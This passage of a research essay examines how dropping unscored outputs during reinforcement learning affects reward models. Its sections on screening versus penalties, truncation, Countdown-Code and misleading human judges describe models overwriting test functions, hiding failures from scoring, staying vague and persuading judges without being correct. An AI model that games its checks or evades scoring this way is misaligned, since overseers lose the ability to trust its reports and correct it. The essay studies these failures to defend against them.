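Reweighting also fails when an answer's chance of being labeled depends on whether it is sound, which the trainer can't see. In the first example with 100 hard answers, the overseers resolve 15% of outputs that look identical, so the trainer counts every label 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times. That turns 10 sound and 5 flawed answers into 67 and 33, so the estimated share of sound answers is still 67%. The correct weights are 5 for a sound answer and 10 for a flawed one, which would give 50 of each. To find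 those weights, the trainer would need to know how many of the 85 unscored answers are sound, which is what the weights are supposed to help estimate.

Inverse-propensity weighting can be unreliable when an answer's chance of being scored is small, even if that chance is known and above zero. If overseers score only one in a hundred answers of some kind, a single label that happens to be favorable counts as 100 sound answers. *A Generalized Doubly Robust Learning Framework for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Prediction* (2022) measured the effect in a recommender system, which must predict whether people would buy an item but learns this only for items they clicked on. As the selection became stronger, the weighting performed much worse, eventually falling behind a method that ignored the selection.

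Doubly robust methods held up better in the same tests. They predict a label for every case and use the weighted labels only to correct those predictions. The large weights then multiply the prediction errors, which are often smaller than the labels themselves. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated chances of being scored are right. When whether a case is left unscored depends on unseen quality, both may be wrong, because the predictions come from the same selective labels.

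### Experiments with missing and tied preferences

Recent experiments test parts of this argument. None of those below combines all three steps needed to test it directly: letting overseers leave outputs unscored when they can't judge them, training a reward model on the rest, and checking that model against the correct scores for the unscored outputs.

The closest study is *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), about an AI service that learns what users like from what they copy. A user copies a response only if it is good and the user is inclined to act. An uncopied response may therefore be bad, or it may be good but of a kind that people rarely copy, such as a friendly conversational reply.

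The researchers used three datasets with complete ratings so they could compare each reward model's predictions with the true ratings. They then hid labels with a probability that depended on the true rating. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely a response is to be good and how likely a user is to act on it, such as by copying it. It then treats each uncopied response as partly good and partly bad, in proportion to those estimates. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predictions explain.

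| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Accounting for selection made the reward model more accurate. When Wang and colleagues stopped their method from learning that some responses are more likely than others to prompt an action, its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The choice of reward model also affected later training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 on one safety benchmark after training with ImplicitRM and 0.77 after training with the reward model that counted uncopied responses as bad.

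The study shows that scoring unlabelled responses as zero by default does damage when many of them are good. Its result for weighting is not a clean test, because that version also counted uncopied responses as bad. The study also did not test dropping the unlabelled responses, which would have left only positive examples.

The guarantee that ImplicitRM is unbiased also depends on correct estimates of the two probabilities, which can't be determined from copying records alone. If users copy 10% of some kind of response, it could be that half of those responses are good and users copy a fifth of the good ones, or that a fifth are good and users copy half of the good ones. Choosing between these explanations requires something else, such as assumptions built into the model. *CausalRM*, also from 2026, weights users' feedback by the chance that they give it, so it too needs accurate estimates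 of those chances.

Ties seem to matter less than missing labels do. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in small puzzles, using comparisons between pairs of predictions. When both predictions in a pair were equally wrong, the researchers either left the pair out or labeled the two as equally good. Including these ties made a small and inconsistent difference. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it reduced the error of a basic method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the new method from 0.078 to 0.085, with wide margins of uncertainty on all four figures. But a tie records a judgment that two outputs are equal, while a void records no judgment, so this result is little evidence about the effect of leaving out pairs that nobody could compare.

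Some datasets use the same label for failed responses and for responses that annotators couldn't judge. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators who audited pairs of responses could choose A, B, a tie, or a fourth option for pairs where both responses were wrong or malformed or where they couldn't judge reliably. It's impossible to tell from that fourth label whether the annotators found both responses bad or couldn't judge them.

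*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some direct evidence that discarded comparisons are worth recovering. Its pipeline used language models and reward models to filter preference pairs, and performance improved when the researchers relabelled discarded pairs and put them back. They call this observation "purely empirical" and do not establish why it happened. The filter had removed pairs for several reasons, so the gain may have come from correcting wrong labels rather than filling in missing ones.

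Voiding can hide the problem from evaluators too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models rank long research reports. Three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports for each task and discussed any disagreement, and the researchers discarded cases where the annotators still couldn't agree. This makes the answer key more reliable, but a reward model could be badly wrong about contested reports without lowering its score. A better check would compare predictions with labels that people gave for a different reason. The 2013 work on film ratings suggests that a company could train a model on ratings of films that users picked for themselves, then test it on ratings of films they watched because the company recommended them. If the predictions fail on the second group, the ratings were not missing at random.

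### Questions that resolve early

Forecasting has a version of this problem because a trainer can score a model's forecasts only on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that knowing a question has resolved can be enough to reveal its answer.

Suppose that in December 2026 a trainer collects 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" Forty of the events will happen by then, and 20 already have, so those 20 questions have resolved to yes. With rare exceptions, a question like this can't resolve to no before its deadline, so every label the trainer has is a yes. A model trained on these labels would learn to answer yes to questions with distant deadlines, even though only 40% of the events will happen.

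The trainer can avoid this by using every question whose deadline has passed and no others. Whoever writes a question sets its deadline before anyone knows the answer, so this choice doesn't favour either answer. Questions with short deadlines may still differ from those with long ones, but the trainer can see that difference. The cases an overseer voids are harder to deal with because there is no date by which all of them will have answers.

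### When unscored cases still count

A trainer can also change the goal of training so that unscored cases count in full. In a 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered an agent that receives a reward on only some episodes (attempts at a task) but whose goal is to do well on all of them. An agent that achieves this goal gains nothing by moving its failures into the episodes without rewards, as it could if those episodes were dropped from training.

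In the simplest version, a random subset of episodes gets a reward. If 50 episodes out of 1,000 do, their average is a fair estimate for the whole 1,000, and a reward model trained on them learns from the same mixture of work it will have to score. In an active version, the agent chooses when to ask for a reward. It can use its 50 requests on the episodes it is least sure about and may learn more from each request, but those 50 no longer represent the rest. If 20 of them are successes, the other 950 may still have a success rate far above 40%.

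Both versions assume that someone can supply the reward when asked. Parisi and colleagues dropped that assumption in their work on Monitored Markov Decision Processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states and earns a reward for each action. The monitored version adds a monitor that sometimes hides the reward, so the agent sees either the true reward or nothing. Hidden rewards still count toward the agent's total.

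*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes solvable cases from unsolvable ones. A case is solvable if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances, for example after pressing a button that turns the monitor on. The agent can then learn what each action is worth and use that knowledge when the rewards are hidden. If even one reward is never observable, the case is unsolvable. The agent can't learn from any amount of experience which of many possible worlds it is in, because they differ only in rewards it can't see.

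For unsolvable cases, they use a cautious rule called the minimax policy. The agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and acts as well as it can under that assumption. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The cautious agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

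A small grid shows what an agent can lose and gain by being cautious. Suppose a treasure worth 1 lies at the end of two paths. The short path takes three steps, and the second step crosses a square whose reward the agent can never see. The long path takes seven steps across squares the agent knows are harmless. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, so the treasure is worth 0.98 by the short path and 0.94 by the long one. An agent that ignores the unseen square takes the short path. A cautious agent assumes the square has the lowest possible reward. If that is −10, it values the short path at about −8.9 and takes the long one. It ends up with about 0.04 less than it could have had if the square is harmless, but avoids a loss of nearly 10 if the square's reward really is −10.

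Caution alone would stop the agent from exploring, because it would avoid every square whose reward it had not yet seen. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore devotes some episodes to seeking unseen rewards. Each time the agent tries an action and sees no reward, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the chance of ever seeing one, so the agent gradually stops seeking rewards that never appear.

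The researchers tested this on a grid like the one above, with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares whose reward of −10 was always hidden. A button turned on the monitor, which subtracted 0.2 from the reward for each step it was on. The best earlier algorithm started with arbitrary guesses about the hidden squares, never received data that could correct them, and kept returning to those squares. The new algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure. It still did so, though much more slowly, when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. It needed about 30% fewer steps if the researchers programmed in how the monitor worked beforehand. Across 48 test environments, it beat the earlier algorithm in 43 and matched it in the other five.

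The best policy in that grid also turns the monitor off if it starts on. Turning it off avoids a penalty of 0.2 per step, and the agent has nothing more to learn. The agent isn't escaping a bad score, because hidden rewards count as much as visible ones.

With an overseer who scores from 0 to 1, the approach would treat voids differently depending on the kind of output. Half of the deep analyses in the earlier example went void. If the resolved ones are typical, each analysis would be worth 0.9, instead of the 0.45 they average when voids score zero. A kind of output that the overseer never resolves would get zero.

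The algorithm is far from usable on language models, since it counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and a model rarely writes the same text twice. It also estimates each reward by averaging the rewards it has observed. In the grid, entering a particular square always gave the same reward, so one observation was enough. But hard answers that look alike may be sound or flawed. If an overseer confirms 10 of the sound ones and catches 5 of the flawed ones, this algorithm would also estimate that 67% of them are sound.

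## Whether trained models drift toward outputs that cannot be scored

The arithmetic of training shows that an overseer who drops voided outputs may remove all pressure on a model to keep its answers judgeable. But the resolution rate won't fall unless something also makes unscored outputs more common, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

Truncated responses come closest to a natural experiment, because they go unscored much as vague ones do. Researchers can also raise the length limit, let the response finish and see whether it would have been right, which an overseer cannot do with a vague answer.

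### One model, three treatments

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using training runs that differed only in how they treated truncated responses. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 16 attempts at each problem. They published the results as curves without end values, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

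| Treatment of truncated responses | Share truncated | Accuracy of finished responses | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as zero | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Dropped, but counted as zero in the baseline | Fell more slowly | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Dropped and left out of the baseline | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The order of the three treatments matches the earlier derivation, in which training favors finished responses most strongly under the first treatment, less under the second and not at all under the third. But the derivation predicts only that nothing would stop truncation from rising under the third treatment, and does not explain why responses exceeded the limit.

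The rise in accuracy among finished responses is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy problems, of which 90 finish and 72 are right, and 100 attempts at hard problems, of which 50 finish and 20 are right. Its accuracy is 66% on finished responses and 46% overall. If the easy results stay the same but only 20 of the hard attempts finish, and 8 are right, accuracy rises to 73% on finished responses and falls to 40% overall. This reproduces the whole bottom row of the table, although the finished answers are no more accurate on either kind of problem.

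He and colleagues then tested the models on AIME 2024 with limits of up to 32,000 tokens, which truncate few responses. All three treatments gave the same accuracy. So the model that left more and more responses unfinished had not become worse at mathematics, but its higher accuracy on finished responses did not lead to better results when it had room to finish.

This test also helps show which responses went over the limit. If only failures had, overall accuracy in training would have stayed level, as in the earlier example where half the failures go void. Overall accuracy fell, but the model's ability seems not to have, so the limit was probably cutting off attempts that would have succeeded. When training counts only finished responses, a model can lose correct answers this way and still score higher, as long as it loses a larger share of its wrong ones. If a model with 60 right and 40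 wrong answers loses 10 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, its resolved score rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

He et al. suggest another reason for the lack of improvement at 32,000 tokens. As more responses were truncated, fewer were left to learn from, so each training step used a smaller effective batch. That could make learning slower and noisier, but it doesn't explain why responses grew longer.

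They decided against dropping truncated responses in their final recipe because scoring them as zero did little harm. The concern behind dropping was that zero scores would permanently limit the model. In the main run for their mathematics model, the first stage of training cut the average response on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but the models before and after this stage were about equally accurate when given 32,000 tokens. When they raised the limit in later stages, responses became longer again and accuracy improved, so the zero scores had not permanently limited the model.

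### Other models and other length limits

Results from other models are more favourable to dropping. The earlier comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used a model of the same size, trained in four stages. Dropping helped in the first stage, at 8,000 tokens, when about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. It helped less in the second, at 16,000, and hardly at all in the third, at 24,000, and it hurt in the fourth, at 32,000.

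The paper attributes the reversal in the fourth stage to brevity, since the penalised model learned to fit its reasoning within the limit. If this were the whole explanation, raising the limit for both models would close the gap between them. The researchers tested the two fourth-stage models with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Dropping, 32,000 | Penalising, 32,000 | Dropping, 64,000 | Penalising, 64,000 |
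|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

On the first three benchmarks, the model trained with dropping gained more from the extra room, so unfinished answers explain some of its lower scores. On the last, the gap stayed at about three points. The mathematics gaps could be due to chance, because each AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Dropping therefore lowered scores modestly at this stage, mainly in coding, which the fourth stage did not train directly.

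*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that the developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters, found the opposite, that dropping helps a model use longer limits, such as 64,000 tokens, after training. This is plausible because a penalty at 32,000 tokens teaches a model to stop before that point even when a problem needs more. The table also fits the claim, since it shows larger gains from extra room with dropping. But the penalised model still scored higher at 64,000 tokens on all four benchmarks. The two projects used models of different sizes and different training problems, so neither result refutes the other.

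Dropping does not even lengthen responses consistently. *Part I* trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, under several token limits. Dropping led to longer responses than ordinary training at a limit of 20,000 tokens but shorter ones at 8,000, where He and colleagues saw the reverse. In the 8,000-token stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the average response fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps. That run probably used dropping, because the models that went on to later stages had trained that way.

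One possible reason for the disagreement is that training on finished responses favours whatever length is associated with correct answers. Wrong attempts are often longer, since the model tries one approach after another. When they are, favouring correct answers also favours shorter responses, so fewer reach the limit. When long reasoning succeeds more often than short reasoning, the same training pushes responses toward the limit. On this account, dropping unfinished responses removes a safeguard, but the direction of the drift depends on the model and the problems.

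*Part I* also examined responses that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In the model that had already learned to follow instructions, these made up a growing share of truncated responses under ordinary training. With dropping, the share fell and stayed low. This counts against the idea that models learn to escape scoring, because endless repetition is an easy way to do so. *Part I* suggests that penalties on unfinished responses had made the model worse at judging when to stop. But the share is measured only among truncated responses, so it can fall even if the number of repetitive responses does not. If 10 of 20 truncated responses repeat themselves and dropping adds 20 more that do not, the share falls from 50% to 25%.

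*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* provides the clearest evidence that dropping truncated responses can lengthen a model's responses. The study varied the percentage of eligible truncated responses that the trainer dropped, where eligible responses had no wrong answer and no repetition. Higher percentages made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. They also made the model's attempts at the same problem more alike, and made its performance peak sooner but at a lower level.

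However, dropping 30% of the eligible responses lengthened outputs about as fast as dropping every truncated response. The dropped responses still counted in the baseline, so the earlier derivation can be extended to this case. If the trainer drops a fraction d of truncated responses and scores the others as zero, the pull toward finishing is 1 − dp times its full strength, where p is the fraction of responses that finish. When 90% of responses finish, dropping 30% of the truncated ones leaves 73% of the pull, while dropping all of them leaves 10%. If this pull were the main influence on length, outputs should have grown at different rates in the two cases. The paper also found that models of this generation tend to write longer responses as training goes on, and even a partial reduction in the pull may have been enough for that tendency to prevail.

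### Screening compared with penalties

Studies of cheating provide a second kind of evidence. In these studies, a monitor (a program or another model) flags outputs that got a high score by cheating. The trainer can penalise the flagged outputs or drop them from training. Dropping them is called screening. Unlike with an ordinary void, the monitor has judged a screened output to be bad, but dropping either one has the same effect on training. These experiments therefore show how well dropping outputs controls unwanted behaviour.

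Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two on programming problems in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in a setting with a deliberate flaw that let the model's code replace the function meant to test it. An output counted as cheating if it passed its own replacement test but failed the real ones. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without any countermeasure, it cheated in about 79%.

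The researchers first used a perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests. Averaged over three runs, penalties reduced cheating to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in a setting without the flaw. The cheating that remained after screening surprised the researchers because no cheating output had contributed to training. Cheating had slowly increased during the screening runs.

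One explanation is that screening removes the flagged outputs but not the habits that go with them. Some answers replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These did not count as cheating, so they earned full reward, and attempts to replace the test became more common. When a model with this habit fails to solve a problem, its answer does count as cheating.

Another explanation is that a screened output is worth more to the model than an honest failure. A right answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong one that ran earned 0.5, and at the start the model solved about 20% of the training problems. On a problem that it solves one time in five, an honest attempt averages 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1 points. A screened output has the same effect as one that scores this average. The penalty for cheating was 3 points, which left a cheating output with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. A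 model could therefore gain by having its failures screened but not by having them penalised.

Imperfect monitors made the difference larger. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating outputs and misses the rest, which earn 3.5 points. With a baseline of 1.1, the average advantage of cheating is

- with screening: 0.1 × (3.5 − 1.1) + 0.9 × 0 = +0.24
- with penalties: 0.1 × (3.5 − 1.1) + 0.9 × (0.5 − 1.1) = −0.30

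Under screening, a cheat that the monitor catches isn't penalized, so even a rare success makes cheating worthwhile. Vague answers would be worthwhile for the same reason if an overseer left most of them unscored and occasionally marked one right.

The experimental results broadly match this arithmetic. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The penalty run used a monitor that was right 90% of the time, but the researchers found that the penalty was too small because cheating still earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. They calculated that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1.

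Screening's one advantage was that, at the same monitor accuracy, it left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at programming than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When a monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, screening wastes that answer, whereas a penalty teaches the model to avoid good code. This supports the defenders' case for voiding. But heavy screening is also risky, because the few cheats the monitor misses can dominate the remaining outputs. This happened in one run where the monitor removed more than half of the outputs.

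*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per setup, found that cheating generally took hold in fewer runs when the monitor influenced training more strongly. Screening had the weakest influence of the methods compared, but the paper still recommends it for monitors that read a model's internal activity.

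### Removing examples before reinforcement learning

Dropping worked much better at an earlier stage of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game where they combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model submits one file with its answer and another that tests it. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, or by changing the test or the problem so that a wrong answer passes.

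Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as trainers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it imitated these solutions first, it cheated in 96% of its final answers after reinforcement learning.

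When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage and left everything else unchanged, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of problems without cheating, the best result of any countermeasure they tested. Cheating would still have earned full reward, but the model almost never tried it, so training had almost no cheating to reinforce.

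This success does not contradict the results for screening, because the incentives were different. Another model had written the examples, so the trained model could not affect which ones the researchers removed. Imitation also has no baseline, so removing an example only takes away a push toward similar outputs and does not protect them from a penalty.

A filter that misses some examples may only delay the problem. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. When the share was 5%, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% during reinforcement learning, compared with roughly half for the larger shares. But Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% with all three shares, taking longer when the share was smaller.

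Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest penalty, a successful cheat earned 0.25 points, while an honest failure earned zero. The penalties probably worked because the model could learn to solve most of the problems, which earned a full point. Wong and colleagues' model usually failed when it was honest, so it had more to gain from a cheat that earned slightly more than a failure.

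### Why unscored outputs become more common

These experiments leave open several possible causes of the drift where it occurs. One is refuge, in which the model learns to make an attempt unscorable when it is going badly. Another is a lifted penalty, since a default score of zero discourages unscorable outputs and dropping them from training does not. A third is spillover, in which training rewards a habit in scored outputs that makes other outputs impossible to score.

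Removing the penalty is enough to explain why a model writes more than one trained with it, as in the final stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. But it cannot by itself explain why truncation rose steadily in He and colleagues' experiment, because removing the pressure to be brief does not give the model a reason to write more and more.

Spillover could supply that pressure. Suppose response lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 6,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000, so about 16% exceed a limit of 8,000. If longer reasoning succeeds more often among finished responses, training might raise the average to 7,000, and about 31% would then exceed the limit. Truncation would nearly double even though no truncated response had been rewarded. He and colleagues and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* both give every token equal weight, which may contribute because a long right answer receives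 a larger total push than a short one. A long wrong answer also receives a larger push in the other direction, so equal weighting favors length only where long finished responses are usually right.

Spillover also fits the screening experiment, in which attempts to replace the test became more common in answers that earned full reward. Refuge would predict more cheating there too, but it would not explain why the model also began trying to replace the test when its answers were correct.

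The direct evidence for refuge is weak. Refuge predicts that, on any given problem, attempts headed for failure will go unscored more and more often compared with attempts headed for success. No experiment described here measured this. The 32,000-token test by He and colleagues compared average accuracy and did not follow individual responses. Overall accuracy in that test fell during training, so successful attempts were probably going over the limit too, as spillover predicts. The fall in repetition in *Part I* also counts against refuge, though only slightly because of how the researchers measured it.

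But length is a poor test of whether models drift toward outputs that cannot be scored. To avoid a score by running past the length limit, a model must keep writing for perhaps thousands of tokens after an attempt goes wrong, whereas to avoid one by being vague, it only has to change its last sentence, when it has the most evidence about whether the attempt succeeded. Vagueness might therefore be much easier to learn. These results make spillover, with a lifted penalty, the best explanation for truncation, but they leave open what would happen with vague answers.

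How misleading the resolved score is depends on the cause of the drift. Under spillover, unscored outputs may be nearly as good as scored ones, and the main loss is that the overseer can check fewer outputs. If the cause is refuge, failures increasingly end up among the unscored outputs, so the resolved score rises even though the work does not improve.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

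In all of these experiments, a length limit, a program or another model determined which outputs went unscored. A decisive experiment would instead let human overseers decline to judge, but researchers could first run a cheaper version with truncated responses.

In the version that needs fewer resources, the trainer would set a limit of 8,000 tokens but let every response continue out of sight, up to 32,000 tokens, and record whether it reached the right answer. One group of runs would drop the responses that passed 8,000 tokens and leave them out of the baseline. A comparison group would score those responses by their eventual answers, so that long responses were neither penalized nor protected. To keep the amount of training data equal, the comparison group would drop the same number of responses at random.

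If truncation grew equally in both groups, dropping truncated responses would only have removed a penalty. If it grew more in the group where they were dropped, the hidden answers would help to show why. Suppose that before training, 10% of the attempts headed for success and 10% of those headed for failure pass the limit. If training raised these figures to 15% and 50% on the same problems, the model would have learned to avoid low scores by running past the limit when it was likely to fail. If both rose to 30%, spillover would be the better explanation.

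The full version would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the graders do not, such as specialised questions in physics. Graders would mark each answer right, wrong or impossible to judge. A vague answer may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, so the researchers would separately ask the model to commit to one answer and keep that answer out of training. They could then compare dropping the answers marked impossible to judge with scoring them by these committed answers. Graders might also start judging differently as they saw more evasive answers. To detect this, the researchers could mix a fixed set of old answers into the graders' work and check whether the verdicts on those stayed the same.

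Such an experiment would need many runs. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either suppressed cheating completely or ended with a lot of it. If a quarter of runs drifted this way, three runs would all look safe 42% of the time, but ten would only about 6% of the time. At 256 outputs per step for 200 steps, as in that study, each run would require 51,200 human judgments, or about 1,700 hours at two minutes each. Researchers could reduce the grading work by training a model to imitate the graders, including their decisions not to judge. They would still have to compare the imitator with human graders throughout, because training could lead the tested model toward answers that the imitator scores but people would leave unscored, or the reverse.

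## Whether another treatment of unresolved cases does better

An overseer who cannot judge a case can drop it or handle it another way. Each alternative to dropping changes the effective reward for an unresolved case, and therefore which outputs benefit from being hard to judge. The alternatives also differ in how much judging they require and how much anyone has tested them in training.

### Forcing a verdict

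Overseers who must mark every output right or wrong have to guess when they cannot tell. If they approve 70% of the answers they cannot judge, such an answer earns more reward on average than a checkable one with a 60% chance of being right. The model can also raise that approval rate by becoming more persuasive, whether or not its answers improve.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on people's verdicts made models more convincing to judges with limited time but no more correct. The same year, Lang and colleagues, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed judges who see only part of what happened and so may be unable to tell an agent that hid an error message from one that never caused an error.

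A judge who sees only part of the evidence can reward misleading work, even if the judge reasons perfectly and the model says nothing false. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a judge thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact would raise this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, would lower it to 20%. If the judge rewards information by how much it seems to improve the forecast, measured on a logarithmic score, the first fact alone seems to be worth about 0.31 and the two together about 0.04, so the model gets more reward by leaving out the second fact.

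Newer experiments use automated checkers in place of people. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policy was a program with ten inputs, such as the user's role, so the researchers could calculate which inputs had decided each case. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited inputs were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this checker's average score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight inputs when three had decided the case. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871.

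One flawed checker, a language model acting as judge, did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues found that errors were harmless when they left the ranking of explanations intact. Before training, they measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The figure was 21% for the checker that the model being trained exploited. In ten further runs with that checker, the true score always ended lower than with exact scoring, though by varying amounts. An overseer could test human judges in the same way, using cases with known answers, before forcing them to give verdicts.

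Random guesses are harder to exploit, since wording can't influence them, but they teach the model nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested random rewards on logic puzzles. In some runs they rewarded checkable attempts by lottery, with the same average reward that a real check would have given at the start. They paired each lottery run with a matching run that used a real check. In nine pairs, that starting average was lower than the fixed reward for an uncheckable verdict. All nine lottery runs collapsed into uncheckable verdicts, but five of the nine runs with a real check did not. Real checks helped because the model's attempts improved. In two pairs where checkable attempts earned a higher average reward than uncheckable verdicts, 86% and 87% of attempts were valid by the end with real checks, compared with 77% under the lottery.

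### Charging for a void

If a void scores zero or less, the model learns to favor work that is easy to check. In the earlier choice between a deep analysis and a simple calculation, where voids scored zero, the analysis scored higher only if the overseer could resolve more than two thirds of analyses. That threshold rises to 79% if a void scores minus half a point, and to 84% if it scores minus one. The cautious rule for rewards that an agent can never observe is milder, because it applies a worst-case assumption only to kinds of output that are never resolved.

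The graded length penalty in *DAPO* is a compromise. A right answer that finishes just before the limit loses almost the full point but still scores about 0, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer. The model also gains from each small reduction in length, instead of suddenly losing reward at the limit.

To apply this idea to vague answers, an overseer needs a measure that rises before an answer becomes impossible to judge. Grading time might work. If graders give up after 30 minutes, the penalty could start at 20 minutes. This could be unfair to summaries of difficult papers, which take longer to check however well the model writes them, but GRPO would remove much of that unfairness because it compares only summaries of the same paper.

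Another possibility is to pay a small fixed amount for work that nobody inspects. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes such a contract for a user who wants an AI provider to run an advanced model instead of a cheaper one. The user inspects short responses and pays $0.47 for each one judged favourably, but pays $0.03 for each long response without inspecting it. Ignoring costs, the provider earns more on average from an inspected response if the chance of a favourable verdict exceeds 0.03/0.47, or about 6%.

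Penalties for wrong answers also affect what a void is worth. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −λ, and "I don't know" 0. In this experiment the model abstained, not the overseer, who had an answer key and could grade every answer. If p is the model's accuracy when it answers (here it is not the resolution rate), Chow's rule implies that answering beats abstaining only if λ is below

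λ* = p/(1 − p)

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which makes λ* about 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the test problems. The table shows how often it abstained after 100 training steps.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Share of problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (λ*/4) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
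| 1.88 (0.8λ*) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25λ*) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (4λ*) | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

The model kept answering under a penalty slightly above λ* because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. Under the largest penalty, its accuracy reached only 80% and 77% in the two runs, short of 90%. It then abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

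If voids score zero, as abstentions do, a large penalty λ for wrong answers could lead a model to give mostly answers that can't be judged instead of honestly abstaining. Deducting c points for a void lowers the accuracy above which a checkable answer scores better on average than a void to (λ − c)/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, this threshold is 50% if voids have no penalty and zero if they have the same penalty as wrong answers. The overseer could still give zero to a plain "I don't know", which is easy to recognise.

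But that combination penalises good work that is difficult to check. In the earlier example, the overseer resolved only half of the deep analyses and found 90% of those right. If wrong answers and voids each lose a point, the analyses average 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.10. Training would then favour "I don't know" over an analysis that is right 90% of the time.

Rewards can change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on harder logic puzzles with the reward for checkable attempts set slightly below the threshold. The share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. When they first rewarded only verified answers and then switched to the same low reward, the share stayed at 67% or more in all three runs. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, report that in a coding system, rewards that adapted during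 training maintained pressure from oversight better than fixed ones and reduced hallucinated incorrect attempts.

### Auditing at random

In a random audit, every output has the same chance f of a thorough judgment. The trainer weights each audited score by 1/f, as in the lottery that gives traders in decision markets a reason to report honestly.

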